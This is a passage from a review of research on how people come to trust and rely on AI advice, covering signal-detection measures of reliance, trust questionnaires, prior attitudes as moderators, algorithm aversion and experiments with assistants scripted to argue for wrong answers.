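| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 10 of 70 (14%) | 16 of 88 (18%) |
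| d' | about 0.67 | about 0.44 |

With explanations, users make six more correct judgements, where a correct judgement means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. But they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a larger share of the answers they accept is wrong. They make more correct judgements because they accept 18 more answers, of which 12 are right and 6 are wrong. With an AI this accurate, almost anything that makes users accept more answers increases the number of correct judgements. Users who accepted every answer without reading it would make 80 correct judgements.

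The explanations in this example lowered the users' threshold for accepting an answer, and they must also have narrowed the gap in convincingness between right and wrong answers. If d' had stayed at 0.67 while users came to accept 90% of the right answers, they would have accepted about 73% of the wrong ones, but they accepted 80%.

If the AI were right only half the time and users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, explanations would lower the share of correct judgements from 62.5% to 55%. These explanations raise the team's accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time and reduce it if the AI is right less often than that. A gain in team accuracy can therefore come from users accepting more answers, both right and wrong, and it may turn into a loss when the AI is used on harder cases.

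In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied d' to ten sets of real decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements of whether videos were deepfakes. They also calculated the response bias c, which measures how readily people accept advice, whether good or bad. It equals minus half the sum of the two z values. A negative c means a tendency to accept. In the invented example, c falls from about −0.34 to −1.06.

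The real decision-makers studied by Berger and colleagues tended to reject the AI's advice. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of about 0.43, almost the same as for the invented users with explanations, who accepted nearly everything. The comparison is loose because the study counted only cases of initial disagreement, while the invented example counts all cases. But it shows that people can be equally poor at telling right advice from wrong whether they tend to reject advice or accept it.

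z is infinite at 0% and 100%, which is a problem because a person who sees only a few wrong answers may well accept all of them. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses the standard correction. This correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, so someone who accepts 8 out of 8 gets a rate of 8.5 out of 9, or 94%.

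### Comparing answers before and after advice

A user who accepts an answer has not necessarily relied on it. If a dermatologist already thinks a mark is a melanoma and the AI agrees, nobody can tell whether the AI made any difference, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Schemmer and colleagues therefore had people answer each question alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They counted only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, and calculated two rates:

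relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both AI reliance (switching to the AI's answer when it is right) and self-reliance (keeping one's own answer when the AI is wrong). In the hotel review experiment, AI reliance was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, while self-reliance was 71.9% and 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance of the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would have an AI reliance of 30% and a self-reliance of 70%, almost exactly what this group had. These people were mostly reluctant to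 switch. The two rates must add up to more than 100% to show that people can tell right advice from wrong. The total was about 101% without explanations and 108% with them, so this ability was almost absent without explanations and only slightly better with them.

Even that improvement is uncertain. Schemmer and colleagues found no significant fall in self-reliance, and argued from this that explanations had not simply made people rely more on the AI. But a fall could have gone undetected. The direct test is whether explanations affect people's responses to right and wrong advice differently. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a test on a similar pattern of results. Explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, and did not significantly change how often they corrected wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with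 them). But the effect on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the result is no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

The opposite shift can also mislead. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image classification experiment with 126 people, explanations shown with confidence scores raised self-reliance but lowered AI reliance. People may have become warier of all advice, which would look like better resistance to bad advice to anyone who checked only self-reliance.

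The measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI make the same mistake, even though a doctor may not reconsider a wrong diagnosis once the AI confirms it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used a traditional definition that counts a shared mistake as overreliance if the person sticks to it, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Rates of "overreliance" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

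Asking people to answer first may also make them think harder or become attached to their first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept reliance on the AI low. Each of a person's rates also rested on only about four cases, since most of the 16 reviews produced either agreement or a disagreement that counted towards the other rate. The measures apply only to questions with a definite right answer. When a language model drafts a letter and the user rewrites half of it, there is no single act of acceptance to count.

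Accepting a wrong answer from an AI can still be sensible if the AI is right four times in five and nothing about that answer reveals the error. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It also defines a restricted version of this ideal, which must follow the AI as often as the real users did but can choose the best cases for doing so. The gap in performance between the ideal and the restricted version is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, and the gap between the restricted version and the real users is the loss from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow the AI from cases where they shouldn't.

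Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. An ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when almost every question is unique, and the main estimate was deliberately high, which could exaggerate the loss. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

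### Why trust ratings and behaviour can diverge

In the hotel review experiment, explanations changed what people did but not how much trust they reported. People who reported more trust switched to right advice more often, but they also gave up right answers for wrong advice more often. Their ratings reflected a general readiness to accept advice, so a questionnaire can predict behaviour without measuring whether trust is calibrated.

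Trust is also often a weak predictor of whether people follow an AI's advice. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the AI and how much they followed its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. People with less trust made more use of the evidence behind the AI's verdicts. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who checks a claim and finds it correct will follow the AI without trusting it much.

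People can trust a system and still not rely on it if they trust themselves more. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than their own ability. A novice and an expert could therefore give an AI the same trust rating, but only the novice would rely on it.

Researchers disagree about what the questionnaires measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same fact-checking figures but interprets the trust scale as a measure of "subjective reliance". *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) avoids such scales because people misinterpret the items and answer them unreliably. It treats reliance as "demonstrated trust" instead, but people also follow advice for reasons other than trust. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend measuring both self-reported trust and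 reliance.

Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, similarly suggest asking people how well they understand a system and then testing them. People who think they understand the system but fail the test are likely to misjudge when to use it.

### Wrong answers, stakes and a comparison group

Researchers can't measure how often people accept wrong answers unless the AI gives some. An AI that is right 86% of the time would make about two mistakes in 16 reviews, so Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews that gave each person eight mistakes. These people therefore saw a much less accurate AI than they would in ordinary use, and their overall accuracy can't be generalized to that setting. Their acceptance rates may generalize better, but only if people would treat each answer the same way after seeing fewer mistakes.

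The number of wrong answers matters too. If the figures in the invented example came from one person judging 100 answers in each condition, the fall in d' from 0.67 to 0.44 could easily be chance, because it would depend heavily on how that person responded to 20 wrong answers.

Experiments on trust also need stakes, for the reasons Jacovi and colleagues gave. Mehrotra and colleagues found some element of risk in 78% of the user studies they reviewed, usually points or a bonus. Only one used a task that was itself dangerous, taking apart vehicle batteries. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a base payment of €5.83, so a perfect score on the 16 reviews added €1.92. Someone who skims an explanation for 12 cents might read it carefully if a patient's health were at stake. Acceptance rates from such experiments are therefore a poor guide to rates in a clinic,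 though comparing two groups with the same incentives can still be informative.

That comparison needs a group that sees the same AI answers without explanations. If the other group gets no advice at all, the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of the advice. Showing the same people the same cases twice, as in the dermatologists' experiment, mixes the effect of the explanations with that of a second look. Assigning people to groups at random avoids both problems. If the explanations come with confidence scores, another group should see the scores without the explanations.

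Another group could see meaningless explanations, like the randomly highlighted words that Papenmeier and colleagues used. If these raised acceptance of wrong answers as much as real explanations did, people would probably be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

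## How do prior attitudes toward AI change trust and the way an explanation is read?

A prior attitude is a person's leaning for or against AI before they encounter a particular system. It might raise or lower their trust regardless of what the system shows them, or it might change how an explanation affects their trust. Writers often treat these two claims as one, though the evidence for the first is much stronger. Random assignment spreads enthusiasts and sceptics evenly between the people who see explanations and those who don't, so researchers can estimate the average effect of explanations. However, the effect can vary greatly from person to person.

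### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, *Trust in Automation*, sorts the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task's risk, the person's workload and their confidence in doing the task alone. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. Some of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar systems, and the rest develops during use.

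All three layers can affect a dermatologist before the skin system gives its first diagnosis. The doctor may be wary of machines in general, have a full waiting room, and have heard colleagues praise the system. A prior attitude here means the doctor's general wariness plus whatever they have learned beforehand. It excludes what they learn from using the system, including the aversion some people develop after seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

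Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with about two in five in advanced economies. The survey can't determine whether this gap comes from culture, from the kinds of AI people use in each country, or from how they answer rating scales.

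In a US sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that frequent AI users rated chatbots higher on both cognitive trust (roughly, belief in a system's competence) and affective trust (feeling comfortable with it). The causation could run either way, since people who like AI presumably use it more. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 40 healthcare studies, also lists age, gender and earlier exposure to AI among the influences on trust. Only 15 of those studies defined trust, and no two used the same definition, so the size of these influences is hard to judge.

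### What counts as moderation

A moderator is a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. A simple equation separates moderation from a direct effect of attitude:

trust = a + b × explanation + c × attitude + d × (explanation × attitude)

Let "explanation" be 1 for people who see one and 0 for people who don't, and let "attitude" be −1 for a sceptic, 0 for someone neutral and +1 for an enthusiast. Then a is a neutral person's trust without an explanation, and b is how much an explanation adds to it. The direct effect of attitude is c, the amount each step towards enthusiasm adds to trust when there is no explanation. An explanation changes a person's trust by b + d × attitude, so only d measures moderation. If d is zero, an explanation changes everyone's trust by the same amount, however much sceptics and enthusiasts differ in their trust.

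In an invented example on a seven-point scale, a is 4, b is 0.3 and c is 1:

| | Sceptic's trust, without and with explanation | Enthusiast's trust, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation (d = 0) | 3.0 and 3.3 | 5.0 and 5.3 |
| Moderation (d = 0.4) | 3.0 and 2.9 | 5.0 and 5.7 |

With equal numbers of sceptics and enthusiasts, the average effect of the explanation is 0.3 in both rows. In the second row, though, the explanation slightly lowers sceptics' trust and raises enthusiasts' trust by more than twice the average.

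Measuring whether explanations affect sceptics and enthusiasts differently takes a lot of people. Suppose 200 sceptics and 200 enthusiasts take part, and half of each group sees explanations. Researchers estimate the average effect by comparing the 200 people who saw explanations with the 200 who didn't. To find out whether the effect differs between sceptics and enthusiasts, they have to estimate it separately for each group, comparing 100 people with 100, and then compare the two estimates. The margin of error on the difference is twice as large as the one on the average effect, so detecting a difference as big as the average effect takes about four times as many people.

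*CompanionSim* reports that women had less cognitive trust in chatbots that behaved like companions, while men showed no significant effect. These results don't establish that gender was a moderator, because that would require a direct test of the difference between women and men.

Two other problems can produce a misleading d. If researchers measure attitudes after people have seen the explanation, the explanation may already have changed those attitudes. An enthusiast who starts at 6.8 on a seven-point scale can barely go up, so explanations will seem to work better on sceptics even if they don't.

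Like the average effect of explanations, d bears on calibrated trust only if researchers estimate it separately for right and wrong answers.

### Telling people what an AI is like

The best evidence that attitudes directly affect trust comes from experiments that try to change those attitudes. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited 310 people to try a mental health support chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to be told that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about users' well-being, or that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Everyone then talked to it for about 30 minutes, decided whether they would recommend it to a friend, and rated it. For 160 participants the chatbot was the language model GPT-3, and for the other 150 it was ELIZA,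 a much simpler rule-based program.

Most people believed the friendly and neutral descriptions of the chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that it cared believed this, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives. Only 44% of those told that it was manipulative believed it, and another press account puts this figure at 24%. Talking for half an hour with a chatbot that seemed helpful may have been enough to dispel the warning.

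Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that people who thought the chatbot cared also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it groups people by what they believed rather than by what the researchers had told them. A pleasant conversation might have led someone to conclude both that the chatbot cared and that it was trustworthy. The randomized part of the experiment does show that a sentence or two of description can change what people think a chatbot wants.

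Trust that rises because of a label is unwarranted by the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, since the label doesn't improve the system. With GPT-3, however, the system's behaviour may have changed too. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who believed the AI was caring became more positive towards it, and that it then became more positive in return. People who believed it was manipulative set off the opposite cycle. The cycle did not appear with ELIZA, which can't adapt to a user's mood in this way. So some of the difference in ratings may have been a fair response to differences between the conversations, which users' expectations had helped to create.

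AFP (2023) reports that the descriptions of the chatbot had a much stronger effect with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, although people who expected a caring chatbot still generally trusted ELIZA. The researchers suggested that giving users lower or more negative expectations of AI might be desirable. Their results raise a doubt about this, because people were least likely to believe the negative description.

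Less extreme messages also have an effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted up to five minutes and presented language models as machines, tools or companions. All three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data. Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

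The companion video led viewers to credit language models with more of these capacities than any other group did. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs, but they affected how much people trusted the models' output and how they felt about the models. People's beliefs about what an AI is can therefore change separately from their trust in it.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues replicated the effect on beliefs in a second experiment with 604 people, who also looked up facts with a language model's help. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on responses that contradicted themselves. This is more useful than a general fall in trust, because a contradiction means at least one part of the response is wrong. It also comes closer to moderation, since the video seems to have changed how people reacted to a flaw in the response.

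### Explanations that fit what people already believe

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested whether people's existing beliefs affect what they take from an explanation. These beliefs were about the task, such as which borrowers repay loans, not about AI. But the two experiments measured people's judgements both before and after they saw explanations, which few other studies do.

In the first experiment, 607 laypeople played an investment game for real money. In each round they had 10 units, which they could keep or lend to a borrower. Investors who lent ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether they would repay. Investors could see ten of each borrower's characteristics, including how competitive, patient and agreeable they were.

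Each investor first made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with the help of an AI system that predicted whether the borrower would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw a LIME explanation, with coloured bars showing how much each characteristic had counted for or against repayment. Finally, both groups decided on the original 10 borrowers again without help. The investors got no feedback during the experiment, so they could not learn from results.

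At the start, investors gave the most weight to agreeableness, which the model hardly used. While they could see the explanations, investors reduced this weight by 45% relative to the group that saw only predictions, but they returned to their earlier weighting once the explanations were gone. Investors already tended to avoid very competitive borrowers, and the explanations confirmed that the model treated competitiveness as a sign that a borrower was less likely to repay. The weight investors gave competitiveness more than doubled and was still that high in the final stage. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on how investors weighed any characteristic.

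The explanations also made decisions worse. At the start, both groups chose the more profitable option about 60% of the time. With the AI's help, that rate rose to 63.1% for investors who saw only predictions and fell to 57.5% for those who also saw explanations. In the final stage, without the AI's help, the rates were 62.7% and 56.5%.

Much of the damage involved the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, investors who saw explanations refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for investors who didn't. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so an investor who overruled it because of the long bar for competitiveness was in effect counting the same fact twice.

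People who saw explanations expected the AI to be right 71.8% of the time, and those who didn't expected 70.6%, so a questionnaire about the AI's accuracy would have shown no effect. The explanations changed how much people relied on the AI by changing what they believed about borrowers, with no measurable change in what they believed about the AI.

In the second experiment, which measured beliefs directly, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 people from the German property industry to estimate apartment prices per square metre in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after the main task, participants used sliders to show how many euros they thought each feature added or took away. In the main task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI system's price predictions, and a third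 saw the predictions with explanations from SHAP. This method takes the difference between a prediction and the average and divides it among the inputs, so a balcony might account for an extra €500.

The experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs by an average of €299 per feature, compared with €166 for those who worked alone and €165 for those who saw only predictions. Bauer and colleagues modelled the change as a weighted average:

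belief afterwards = w × belief before + (1 − w) × value shown in the explanation

The weight an expert gives to old beliefs, w, ranges from 0, where the expert adopts the explanation completely, to 1, where the expert ignores it. Explanations shifted about 25 percentage points of weight from the experts' old beliefs to the values shown on the screen.

The shift in the experts' beliefs depended on whether the explanation agreed with them. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if the expert believed that a balcony raised the price and the explanation also showed a positive effect. This was true in about half of the cases. Each extra €100 in the value shown went with about €30 more in the expert's later belief when the explanation contradicted the expert, and about €47 more when it confirmed the expert's view. This difference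 is an interaction like the one d represents, with agreement in place of attitude and belief in place of trust.

Experts' confidence in their beliefs may have made the bias stronger, but this is not established. For beliefs they held with high confidence, the figures were about €15 when the explanation contradicted the belief and €45 when it agreed. For less confident beliefs, they were €34 and €45, and that gap was not significant. As with women and men in the companion study, this doesn't show that the two gaps differ. The difference between them is only about 1.6 times its standard error, calculated from the published standard errors and treating the two sets of beliefs as independent.

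Bauer and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, arguing that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it was welcome. This is true only if the person knows how reliable the source is. An expert who has sold hundreds of apartments has some reason to suspect a model that lowers an apartment's estimated price because it has a balcony. The same caution would help a doctor catch a system that had mistaken a ruler for a symptom. But it protects mistaken beliefs just as well as correct ones. In the investment game, investors kept believing that agreeableness predicted borrowers' behaviour, although the model correctly ignored it for these borrowers.

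The experts also applied their new beliefs to a market where the AI had given no help. They were asked to price an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. If the district had few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations gave much lower estimates than those who had worked alone (€3,140 compared with €4,752). If it had many, they gave higher estimates (€6,092 compared with €5,231). Their estimates were no more or less accurate overall.

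Explanations could therefore widen disagreements between people. Bauer and colleagues imagine recruiters using a system whose explanations sometimes show that being female counted against an applicant. Recruiters who already think women are less productive would take this as confirmation, while other recruiters would mostly disregard it. The experiments did not test this, or whether people rely more readily on wrong predictions when the explanation fits their beliefs, but both would follow from the pattern in the results.

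### Background and expertise

People's knowledge of AI also affects how they read an explanation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without an AI background responded to simulated robots that explained their actions. One robot gave reasons in sentences, another only stated what it was doing, and a third showed only the numbers it had used to choose its action. The numbers did not explain why an action was good, but both groups trusted them too much. People with an AI background were particularly prone to this because they associated numbers with an algorithm whose workings they could in principle inspect, while people without one tended to see the numbers as a sign of intelligence.

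Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 laypeople to choose where to send patrols, with advice from an AI assistant. Participants received written, visual or combined explanations, or none. No kind of explanation made either the officers or the laypeople better at following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Officers who saw the combined explanations reported more trust than other officers, averaging 61 compared with 41 on a scale from −100 to 100, but no kind of explanation affected laypeople's reported trust.

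Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that expertise did not moderate the effect of explanations on appropriate trust, but with 12 officers divided among four conditions, the experiment had almost no chance of detecting a moderating effect. No one could know where crimes would really have happened, so the researchers decided in advance which location counted as correct. The explanations may have contained little to help people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

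The officers' comments are more informative than the statistics. Half of the officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation, and some appreciated the recommendation when it matched their own view. This resembles what Bauer and colleagues found, though the evidence here is thinner. Mehrotra and colleagues also cite a study by Selten and colleagues in which police officers followed AI recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition.

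One officer, who rated their prior trust in such systems at 2 out of 10, called the use of AI in predictive policing "fundamentally wrong because you cannot train a system to do policing". Another comment was that "even explanations will not help in trusting fundamentally biased system". This distrust is more than prejudice. Critics have long argued that predictive policing sends officers back to districts they already police heavily, and an explanation that lists past crimes and escape routes doesn't answer that objection. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the sceptic doubts that the system can keep a contract about fairness, but the explanation addresses only a contract about accuracy.

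General attitudes to AI had no consistent effect on trust. The officers who were more inclined to trust AI beforehand tended to report more trust in the assistant, but the much larger group of laypeople showed no such relationship.

### A direct test of prior trust as a moderator

Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*, come closest to estimating d for trust in AI itself. They studied a simple explanation that describes the human behaviour a system learned from. For example, a self-driving car might come with the statement that its AI learned from how millions of real drivers would react. They expected this to make AI seem more human and therefore more appealing, but it increased people's intention to buy in only one of their first three experiments.

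In a fourth experiment, 376 people read about companion robots in a home for the elderly. Some read that the robots had learned from real care workers, and others read that they had learned from best practice in care. Participants then rated how willing they would be to use the robots for their own parents, from 1 to 7, and how much they trusted AI, from 1 to 9. The estimate of d was −0.085, so the explanation's effect on willingness fell by 0.085 points for each additional point of trust in AI. Based on the published figures, the explanation would raise willingness by about a third of a point at the lowest trust rating, make no difference at a rating of about 5, and lower willingness by about a third of a point at the highest.

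The evidence that an explanation can win over sceptics but put off enthusiasts is marginal, as Dharmaputri and colleagues acknowledge. A d this far from zero would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. The negative effect was borderline significant only for people whose trust was above 8.24 out of 9. The positive effect on sceptics was also borderline, and it appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how empathetic people thought the robot was, which the explanation itself may have influenced.

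Another problem is that participants rated their "pre-existing" trust after reading the scenario, so the explanation may have affected the rating. The experiment also measured willingness to adopt a robot, which is quite different from trusting a particular answer. The results are a reason to test for moderation in larger samples, but they are weak evidence that it works in this direction.

### What trusting and distrustful users rely on

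In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people an AI system's answers with explanations, some of them misleading, and asked what their trust or distrust in each answer was based on. Participants named the explanation about equally often when the answer was right (64.5% of cases) and when it was wrong (65.0%). When the answer was wrong, they named their own knowledge less often (19.9%, compared with 24.6% when it was right) and their trust in the AI itself more often (14.4%, compared with 10.6%).

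Taken at face value, people's stated reasons suggest that general trust in AI plays a small part in how they judge its answers, and a larger part when the answers are wrong. But people can't always tell what influenced them. Someone who likes AI may read its explanations more charitably and then sincerely credit the explanation for their judgment. Their stated reason would then hide the moderating effect of prior attitudes that researchers are looking for.

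The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* compared the information that trusting and distrustful people used. Its 208 participants each saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could open two documents that each verdict was based on. Two-thirds also saw written explanations, while the rest saw only the verdict and the system's stated certainty. After each claim, participants ticked the sources of information they had used.

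Less trusting people tended to use the documents more, but the correlation between trust and document use was weak (−0.29). More trusting people said they used the AI's explanations more often, though this correlation was also weak (0.26). Both results are consistent with trusting users stopping at the AI's explanation and distrustful users opening the documents.

In the published figures, participants with more trust in the AI followed its verdicts more often overall, but the correlation within each of the three groups is negative. Both results could be true only if the groups differed a lot in trust and in how often they followed the AI, but the paper reports no significant difference in either. One set of figures is probably wrong, perhaps because a scale was reversed.

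Participants rated their trust only at the end, so the direction of causation is also unclear. Distrust may have led people to check the documents, but checking may also have lowered trust, because people who checked for other reasons, such as curiosity about the subject, would have discovered that several verdicts were wrong. Careful people might also check more and trust less without either causing the other. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure trust before the first claim, or randomly assign participants to conditions meant to change it, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues did.

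Explanations were assigned at random, so their effect on checking is easier to interpret. Among people without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Written explanations therefore led some people to check less. The experiment does not show whether these were mainly people who already trusted AI, as they would be if prior attitudes changed the effect of explanations.

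## What do people learn from past experience with an AI system?

People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often stop using it, even if it is more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. People who know nothing about an algorithm's record tend to follow its advice more readily than another person's, which is called algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be true because the experiments mostly tested people with different amounts of experience.

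### Before and after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had 361 people act as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts, and after each one they saw their own forecast, a statistical model's forecast and the student's true result. Others saw only their own results, only the model's, or none at all. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

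People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Three further experiments had the same result. In two of them, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the paper's five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw practice results for both the model and the human saw the model do better. As a group, these participants were still among the least likely to choose the model.

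Seeing the model's results gave people more accurate beliefs about it but led them to make worse choices between its rankings and their own. In the largest experiment, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen it perform expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. Even this group expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would themselves. The model was less accurate than newcomers expected, but still more accurate than the participants.

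Seeing the model's errors reduced people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this. Human forecasters made larger errors, but seeing those errors reduced confidence in the humans in only one experiment.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied people who had not seen how well the algorithm performed. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The estimate was the average of many people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either people or an algorithm. Participants moved 45% of the way towards it if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had. Similar differences appeared when people predicted how popular songs would be and how attractive one stranger would find another. When 119 researchers predicted the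 result of the attraction experiment, on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task without showing anyone how the model had performed. Given the choice, 88% of participants bet on the model over another participant, and 66% bet on it over themselves. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. The gap between 88% and 66% suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. Such confidence hurt the accuracy of 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had received the same algorithmic advice.

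People sometimes keep relying on a system after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after it had erred. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

### Learning as a count

A simple model of learning from experience is a running count of a system's successes and failures:

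trust = successes counted ÷ (successes counted + failures counted)

Prior attitudes set the starting numbers. Suppose an optimist begins as if they had already seen 8 successes and 2 failures, so their trust is 80%. A sceptic begins with 2 successes and 8 failures, so their trust is 20%. Both then use a system that is right half the time. If they can check its answers, each adds 5 successes and 5 failures after ten answers. The optimist's trust falls to 65% (13 out of 20), and the sceptic's rises to 35% (7 out of 20).

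If they can't check, they have to count an answer as right when it seems right. Suppose that nine in ten of the system's answers are plausible:

| | Start | After 10 answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist who checks | 80% | 65% | 53% |
| Sceptic who checks | 20% | 35% | 47% |
| Optimist who can't check | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Sceptic who can't check | 20% | 55% | 84% |

As optimists and sceptics gain experience with an AI system, their estimates of its accuracy converge, whether or not they check its answers. If they check, their estimates approach its actual accuracy. Otherwise, their estimates approach the rate at which its answers sound right, and they may take their growing agreement as a sign that they have learned something about its accuracy.

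The size of the starting numbers matters as well as their ratio. An optimist who started with 80 successes and 20 failures would also begin at 80%, but would fall only to 77% after checking ten answers and finding five right. A statistician would combine old and new evidence in the same way if the system's accuracy never changed and the starting numbers reflected real evidence.

Real people don't simply follow the count. They may hold a failure against a machine more than against a person, as Dietvorst's participants did. They may also give extra weight to what they saw first, although order doesn't affect the count. Whether they rely on the system also depends on how good they think they are at the task. Even a perfect count gives only an average, which doesn't help them decide which individual answers to accept.

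### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn about a language model by talking to it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

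The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. A helpful assistant argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed one did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the measure was how often participants switched to its answer. Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation in some experiments and never learned it in others.

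| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Final question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One the person was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One the person was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One the person had right and was sure of | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | One the person had right and was sure of | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | One the person was sure of | 90% | 55% | not tested |

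When people saw the correct answers, they followed the helpful assistant much more often than the unhelpful one. When they didn't, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, they followed the unhelpful assistant somewhat more often (48% against 38%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. That experiment randomly assigned people to see the correct answers or not, so its results can't be due to different kinds of people taking part in each condition.

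People learned only a limited amount, even with feedback. In the first experiment, people who had just seen the unhelpful assistant fail four times in a row still switched to its answer 61% of the time. They knew it was poor, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but they were unsure of their own answers, and a fluent argument for the alternative was apparently enough to make them switch.

Following the helpful assistant was also a mistake in the third experiment, because every assistant was wrong on the final question. Participants had started with the right answer and were 95% sure of it on average. After feedback showed that the assistant had been right in four conversations, 67% gave up the right answer. Without feedback, only 38% did so for an equally helpful assistant. Feedback had taught people that the assistant was usually right, but they couldn't recognise when it was wrong, so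 they were easier to mislead.

### Why people learned so little without feedback

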